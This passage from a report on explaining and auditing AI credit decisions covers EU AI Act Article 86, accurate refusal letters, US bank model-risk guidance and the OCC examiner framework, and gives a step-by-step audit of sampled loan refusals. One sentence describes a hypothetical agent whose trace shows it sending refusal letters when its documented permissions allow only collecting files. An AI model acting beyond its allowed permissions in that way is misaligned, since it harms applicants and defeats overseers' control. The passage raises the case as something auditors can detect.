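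Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the act's general start date. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. It moved Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the regulation doesn't amend or postpone it. The law firm Steptoe confirms that obligations the regulation doesn't specifically address keep their original dates.

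It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act yet, partly because it covers only high-risk systems. The article that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems, and that lawmakers who wanted to delay Article 86 could have added it to the postponed provisions.

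The other reason is an exemption for existing systems. If a high-risk system was in use before the relevant date for Chapter III, the act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this would exempt a loan model in use today from the whole act, including Article 86, unless the lender significantly redesigned it from December 2027 onward. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. The preamble describes the exemption mainly as extra time for companies that supply AI systems, so a court might decide that it doesn't remove a person's right to an explanation from the company using the system.

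The EU didn't postpone Article 86, but a lender with an existing model has a serious argument that it doesn't have to comply yet. Until a court settles the question, answering requests for explanations is safer, and it adds little work for a lender that already prepares explanations under the GDPR.

### Testing letters to the loan applicant

A letter that satisfies one law may not satisfy another. The table shows how different statements of the reasons would probably fare if every law, including Article 86, applied to the decision and Colorado adopted the requirement for principal reasons from its August draft. The lender in these examples operates everywhere and always includes the standard parts in its letters: the model's role, the sources of data and the applicant's rights. No court has ruled on these exact letters.

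| Reasons in the letter | Regulation B | Colorado | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt payments; recent missed payment | Enough | Probably enough | Doubtful, because it doesn't show how the data led to the refusal | Probably enough |
| Recent missed payment | Disputed | Doubtful | Not enough, because it omits the debts | Doubtful |
| Nearly full cards | False reason | False reason | False reason | False reason |
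| Debts, missed payment and nearly full cards | One false reason | One false reason | One false reason | One false reason |
| Score of 70, above our limit of 50 | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| The two real reasons, and how changing either would have affected the decision | Enough | Probably enough | Probably enough | Probably enough |

The letter in the last row could read:

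> We declined your loan application on December 1, 2026 because your debt payments are $2,250 a month, or 45% of your income, and you missed a payment on August 14. Our loan model, version 2.1, used your payslips and credit report to calculate a risk score, and an employee confirmed the result. We would have approved the loan if your debt payments had been $2,000 a month or less, or if you had not missed a payment in the past year. You can ask us for the data we used, correct any mistakes, and ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

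In the United States, the lender would also have to add ECOA's standard paragraph on discrimination and the credit bureau's details. In Colorado, the lender would have to explain how to find out who developed the model and what types of data it used.

The letter doesn't mention the cards, and an applicant who knows they are nearly full may assume they affected the decision. The lender could add that lower card balances would not have changed the decision. This would be the one accurate way to mention U, and it could stop the applicant from paying down the wrong debt. For a tree ensemble with hundreds of features, the lender can't list everything that made no difference, but before sending the letter, it can rerun the model to check each change it mentions.

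## What supervisors and auditors ask a company to show

A refused applicant usually can't rerun the lender's model to check whether the refusal letter is accurate, but supervisors and auditors can ask to see the model, the traces and the test results. The law requires some of what they ask for, but much of it comes from guidance that carries no penalty of its own or from standards that companies adopt by choice. In the United States, the main guidance on bank models lost much of its force in April 2026, and the new version doesn't cover language models.

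### What a model validator checks

The three federal agencies that supervise US banks are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), they divide a validator's work into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Explanations are most useful as evidence of conceptual soundness.

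The validator assesses conceptual soundness by reviewing the model's design, assumptions and data, along with the developers' own tests. For a scorecard, this can mean reading the formula. The agencies accept that reviewing the theory may be less practical for other types of model, and suggest using "interpretability measures" or comparing the model with alternatives instead. A validator of a boosted-tree ensemble might therefore use importance rankings, plots of each feature's effect and attributions for a sample of applicants.

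This can expose faults that the model's results don't show. Neither a comparison with real loans nor conditional attributions would reveal the problem in the 2D − U version of the loan formula, but its negative interventional attribution for nearly full cards should make a validator suspicious.

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the developers expected 70 out of 1,000 borrowers who scored 30 to default, but 110 did. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 90 defaults, so the model underestimates these borrowers' risk. Attributions can't reveal this error, because they can explain a wrong score as well as a right one.

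The lender also can't tell from its own loans whether it was right to refuse the applicant. It refuses everyone with both heavy debts and a missed payment, so it never learns how many of them would have repaid. This makes the 30 points for the combination the hardest part of the formula to test. A validator could look at loans from before the lender adopted the model, or at credit bureau records of how refused applicants repaid other lenders.

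Ongoing monitoring looks for changes in the applicants, the market or the model's accuracy. These changes can also affect the explanations. Suppose the share of applicants with heavy debt payments rises from 50% to 60%, while half still have a missed payment, independently of their debts. The refused applicant still scores 70, but the average score rises from 32.5 to 36. If the lender updates its baseline, debts and the missed payment each account for 17 points of the 34-point difference. If the share with heavy debts rises further and the lender updates the baseline again, the missed payment ranks first, even though the model hasn't changed. The lender should record the date of the baseline so that validators don't mistake a change in the applicants for a change in the model.

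The agencies also call for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get the model changed. The survey by Kaur and colleagues suggests that a meeting where everyone agrees that a chart looks reasonable is weak evidence of effective challenge.

A bank that buys a model may not get its code or training data, but the agencies still consider validation important. The bank can often run the product on its own applications, which is enough to compute permutation importance or test the effect of changing one input at a time.

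### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

For 15 years, US banks followed guidance that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with the text described above, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The new text still has the three parts of validation, but banks are freer to depart from it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

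The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Suppose a lender never tested whether its reason codes match its model. An examiner can't criticize the lender just for departing from the guidance. But if the lender sent letters that gave card balances as a reason when the model doesn't use them, it broke Regulation B, and the change in guidance is no defense.

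The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may need it if they rely heavily on complex models. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, from the consultancy Patomak, notes that the agencies removed their explicit expectations for bank boards.

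Generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". So are fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. This leaves much of a modern loan decision uncovered:

| Part of the decision | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|
| AI agent that collects the payslips and credit report | No, because it is agentic |
| Risk formula fitted to past loans | Yes, unless it is simple arithmetic |
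| Table that refuses anyone who scores 50 or more | No, because it is a fixed rule |
| Language model that drafts the letter | No, because it is generative |

For the uncovered parts, the agencies leave the choice of controls to the bank's own risk management. The law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes a spring 2026 OCC report that lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI. In April the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

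Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI, including its use in lending, in every routine bank examination. The agencies haven't required specific practices and treat the discussions mainly as fact-finding.

### The OCC's framework for its examiners

In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a guide to assessing banks' use of AI and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title comes from an executive order, and the OCC uses the term for everything that US law already defined as artificial intelligence, along with the technology's promise and growing capabilities, rather than for machines that surpass people. The term therefore covers a boosted-tree credit model, although the OCC considers the guide more applicable to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out.

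The OCC's supervisory framework for bank examiners has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It creates no requirements for banks, and they aren't expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks can still use it to anticipate what examiners may ask.

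The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible harm from a system grows. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors a bank could use to classify a system's risk:

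- the consequences of its decisions
- whether the bank can reverse them
- the effect on customers and finances
- the system's autonomy
- the sensitivity of its data
- its explainability
- its provenance
- the scope of its permissions
- its dependence on other systems

Explainability is one of nine factors, and the OCC doesn't prescribe a weight for it. Suppose the lender uses the same language model to read payslips and decide loans. The model is equally opaque in both tasks, but an employee can check an income figure against the payslip in seconds, while a wrong refusal may send someone to a more expensive lender. The lender would have good reason to put loan decisions in a higher risk tier, with more testing and closer human review. The framework doesn't rule out using an opaque model for them.

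Documentation and auditability is a separate component. The OCC places it under assurance, with testing, vendor risk and internal audit, because it is meant to provide evidence that controls keep working. A bank can do this well and still send applicants poor explanations.

Other components indicate which records an examiner might compare. Morrison Foerster says that, before deployment, a bank may document what a system is for, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person has to review its work. Data governance may extend to prompts, outputs and logs. If the lender's document allows its agent only to collect files, but the trace shows the agent sending refusal letters, the controls have failed, however sensible the agent's reasoning text looks. Even a trace recorded with OpenTelemetry's default settings would reveal the failure.

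### Better Markets and the case for lighter rules

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework on November 23. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group's main complaints included the OCC's failure to address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group also said that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

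The first complaint is fair about the framework, which gives applicants no new protection. Regulation B already requires accurate reasons, and the OCC acknowledges that AI doesn't change a bank's legal duties. But applicants have no assurance that an examiner will check the reasons. A framework that directed examiners to rerun a sample of refusals would have provided some assurance.

The complaint about boards seems partly overstated. Morrison Foerster's summary includes a component under which the board and senior management "may" decide how much AI risk to accept and name the executives accountable for it, though this is much weaker than holding them responsible.

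That component also helps explain the charge of inconsistency. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and doesn't require banks to set a separate limit on AI risk, but it suggests that boards may set one. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, but they give a bank little help in deciding whether to set a limit.

In an August 2026 submission to Democrats in Congress, Better Markets (2026) had already asked regulators to bring generative and agentic AI back into the model guidance. The group argued that excluding them lets banks govern their riskiest and least understood systems "with no rulebook". It also wants Congress to protect disparate-impact analysis, which compares a policy's effects on different groups, because AI mostly discriminates through neutral-looking proxies. The group's November report called for independent audits of lending models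 and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

Supporters of lighter rules argue that the old guidance suited statistical models that stay the same until a bank changes them. A bank can validate such a model and use that version for a year, which isn't possible with a hosted language model whose provider may update it next week. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, accepts that rigidly applying the old guidance to language models created uncertainty and slowed their adoption. It also reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation.

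Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in a July speech that harmless uses of AI don't justify heavy oversight, according to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026). Someone who uses AI to summarize a meeting shouldn't need the same paperwork as someone who uses it to refuse loans. The OCC also thinks AI with adequate controls can improve fraud detection, lower costs and expand access to financial services, so delays can hurt customers.

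A second opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the guidance's flexibility as honest rather than a retreat, but warns that examiners still care how a model's outputs shape decisions and reach customers. The first piece goes further, arguing that regulators were right to remove rules that didn't fit but took a risk by not replacing them. It predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests its generative systems and who challenges the results.

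The case for flexibility is convincing for meeting summaries but much weaker for loan refusals. A lender has to give accurate reasons whatever model it uses, and it can't know whether they are accurate without testing them. If the guidance didn't apply, the lender would still need to run those tests, but it wouldn't have to document them in a particular way.

The OCC supervises national banks and federal savings associations, so its framework does not cover state-chartered banks. In September 2026, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published its own playbook, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Many of these banks are well below the $30 billion line in the federal guidance, so the playbook may affect more examinations than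 either federal text does.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes many of these suggestions legal duties. They will apply to credit scoring and hiring systems from December 2, 2027, because of the postponement described in the previous section. The act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

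| Article | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Technical documentation, including the system's general logic and main design choices |
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that help the deployer interpret the output |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee and override the system |
| 19 | Provider | Logs kept for at least six months, if the provider controls them |
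| 26 | Deployer | Use according to the instructions, competent human oversight, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months |

These articles don't require SHAP or any other explanation method. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe a system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". A vendor could therefore sell a credit model without attributions if the deployer could still interpret the score and use it properly. If the vendor supplies attributions, the instructions should state the baseline and how the method treats absent features, because a deployer can't interpret the attributions without this information.

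Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help identify risks and let people monitor the system, but the act doesn't list the fields a credit model's logs must contain. A log with the time, the model version and the score might be enough, although nobody could reproduce a decision from it.

The minimum retention period is also short. If the refused applicant complains in September 2027, nine months after the decision, a lender that kept its logs for only six months would have none left to replay. Other laws often require longer retention. The act lets financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, and under Regulation B, US lenders must keep consumer credit application records for 25 months.

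Article 14 addresses the weakness that the fraud experiments exposed. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The deployer must choose people with the necessary training and authority. Given those experiments, showing reviewers a chart of attributions would be weak evidence that a company meets this duty. A count of the planted errors that reviewers catch would be much better evidence.

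### Accepting a less explainable model

Supervisors also have to decide what to do when the most accurate model is hard to explain. In a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose accepting some of these models if other safeguards are in place. They found that most guidelines on model risk rarely mention explainability and leave it implied in the requirements for documentation and validation. A bank that reads such requirements strictly might reject an opaque model even if it predicts losses better than an explainable one.

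The safeguards could include closer monitoring, stronger control over data and more human oversight. Where models determine how much capital a bank must hold, a supervisor could allow opaque models only for certain types of loan. It could also set an output floor, which stops a model from lowering the capital requirement below a fixed level and so limits the damage if the model is wrong.

This approach suits capital calculations, where the main danger is a loss to the bank, but it works less well for loan refusals. A floor on capital doesn't help someone whose loan the bank wrongly refused, and monitoring average accuracy won't reveal a false reason in one person's letter. Neither Regulation B nor the GDPR lets a company omit an explanation because its model predicts better. A bank could use an opaque model to refuse loans only if it could still find out, by rerunning the model, which facts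 had changed the result.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. It offered principles and case studies instead of detailed tests, and asked whether they were flexible enough for new types of AI. AEPROSER, a Spanish association of outsourcing companies, replied in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It proposed that the board distinguish explainability from "reconstructibility", a company's ability to recover the chain of data, models, outputs, oversight and responsible people behind a decision.

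This resembles Debevoise's distinction between model and process explainability, but it also covers who was responsible for the decision. AEPROSER also suggested adding a case study of a disputed decision, such as a loan refusal, which would test both abilities.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The authority suggests that these banks consider a model's interpretability and explainability when they rate its complexity, so an opaque model may get a higher risk tier and stricter validation. Unlike the US agencies, the authority doesn't exclude generative AI.

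Singapore's central bank went further in its *Consultation Paper on Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), which proposed that financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Controls, including those for explainability and human oversight, would depend on the rating. The proposal covers generative AI and agents, which the US agencies left out of their guidance five months later.

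### Laws, guidance and voluntary standards

Companies can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An outside auditor checks whether the company has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits for its AI systems. The certificate covers this management system and doesn't establish that a particular model is sound or that the reasons given in a letter are true.

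A vendor may list all of these texts together as "compliance requirements", but the consequences of ignoring them differ greatly:

| Text | Type | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Binding rule | Enforcement by regulators or a lawsuit |
| AI Act, Articles 11 to 14, 19 and 26 | Binding law, postponed for credit and hiring systems | From December 2027, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company |
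| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Guidance | None by itself, but regulators can act on unsafe or illegal practices |
| OCC framework and state playbook | Guides for examiners | Possibly a difficult examination |
| UK principles | Supervisory expectations | Pressure from the supervisor to improve |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Guidance | Possibly a worse risk assessment by the supervisor |
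| Financial Stability Board practices | International advice | None directly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | None, unless a contract requires certification |

A bank can follow all the guidance and still break a binding rule. For example, it could validate its model, log every step and obtain a certificate, yet send letters that give false reasons for its lending decisions.

### Auditing a sample of refusals

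An auditor can look for such failures by reworking a sample of real decisions. The US agencies expect a bank's internal auditors to judge whether validation is rigorous, generally without repeating it, and reworking a sample is a practical way to judge this. An outside auditor could use the same procedure.

Suppose the lender decided 40,000 applications last year and refused about 10,000. If a fault affects 1% of refusals, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. The auditor should draw the sample from the list of applications, because a sample of stored traces would leave out every decision that has no trace. The procedure has five steps:

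1. Rebuild the features from the source documents and rerun the model.
2. Recompute the attributions.
3. Compare the results with the letters that applicants received.
4. Change the inputs and see whether the decision changes.
5. Compare the model's recommendations with the final decisions.

**Rerunning the decision.** The auditor reruns the decision with the model version, rules and date recorded in the trace. If the score differs, the lender may have logged the wrong version, lost an input or changed the model without recording it. Starting from the source documents can also reveal data entry errors. Suppose an employee entered the applicant's income as $5,000 a month when the payslips show $6,000. The debt payments of $2,250 would then be 37.5% of income, so D should have been 0 and the score 20. An auditor who started from the stored value of D would get 70 again and miss the mistake.

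The auditor should also compare the model file's hash with one the lender recorded at the time of the decision. Otherwise, the lender could supply a better model for the audit than the one it used. If a language model made the decision, the auditor has to run it many times.

An auditor can check which method the lender used by recomputing the attributions. With all applicants as the baseline, the interventional values for debts, the missed payment and cards are 21.25, 16.25 and 0. If the file contains 10, 17.5 and 10, the software used the conditional version, even if the lender's documents describe the interventional one. Values of 28.3, 21.7 and 0 suggest that the baseline was approved applicants. If the attributions don't add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline score, they may come from a different version of the model. If the file matches the values recomputed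 with the lender's stated method, the lender followed that method, though it may still be a poor one.

The auditor needs to compare the attributions with copies of the letters that went out, because a fault in the last step won't appear in the attributions. Suppose someone updated the table of reason codes and linked the debt flag to the phrase for credit cards near their limit. The scores and attributions would be correct, but the letters would be false. If the auditor finds this in 12 of the 300 letters, the rate is 4%, with a plausible range of 2.3% to 6.9%, or roughly 230 to 690 false letters over the year. The auditor can then search the full records for every letter that used the faulty table, and the lender can correct them.

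Changing the inputs and rerunning the model catches letters that match the attributions but give a false reason. For example, a letter might wrongly cite nearly full credit cards because that reason came from conditional attributions. Clearing the card flag and rerunning the model would expose the error.

The auditor should change the stated reasons one at a time and then all together. If a refusal letter mentions only a bankruptcy, and clearing it changes nothing because the score is still too high, the letter omitted a reason. A refusal may also change only when the applicant fixes two problems at once, so testing each reason alone would make both look false.

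For a language model, the auditor should also change facts that the letter doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name, although 300 cases are too few to detect small effects.

An auditor checking overrides should review all of them or a separate sample of them, because a sample of refusals leaves out people whom employees approved despite a score of 70. If an employee refused someone who scored 30, the letter has to give the employee's reasons, and attributions for the score are irrelevant.

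Overrides can also discriminate even when the model doesn't. Suppose the model recommended refusing 5,000 applicants under 40 and 5,000 older ones, and employees overruled it to approve 250 of the younger applicants but only 100 of the older ones. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and no test of the model would reveal it. The auditor would have to read the files to find out whether the younger applicants had supplied better evidence, such as a corrected credit report.

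A lack of overrides also deserves attention. If employee 118 confirmed all 1,200 refusals they reviewed, spending a median of six seconds on each, the model may have been right every time, or the employee may have missed its errors. To find out, the auditor can have a different employee review 100 of the files without seeing the score. If that employee finds wrong incomes or outdated credit reports that employee 118 missed, the lender can't credibly describe the original reviews as human oversight.
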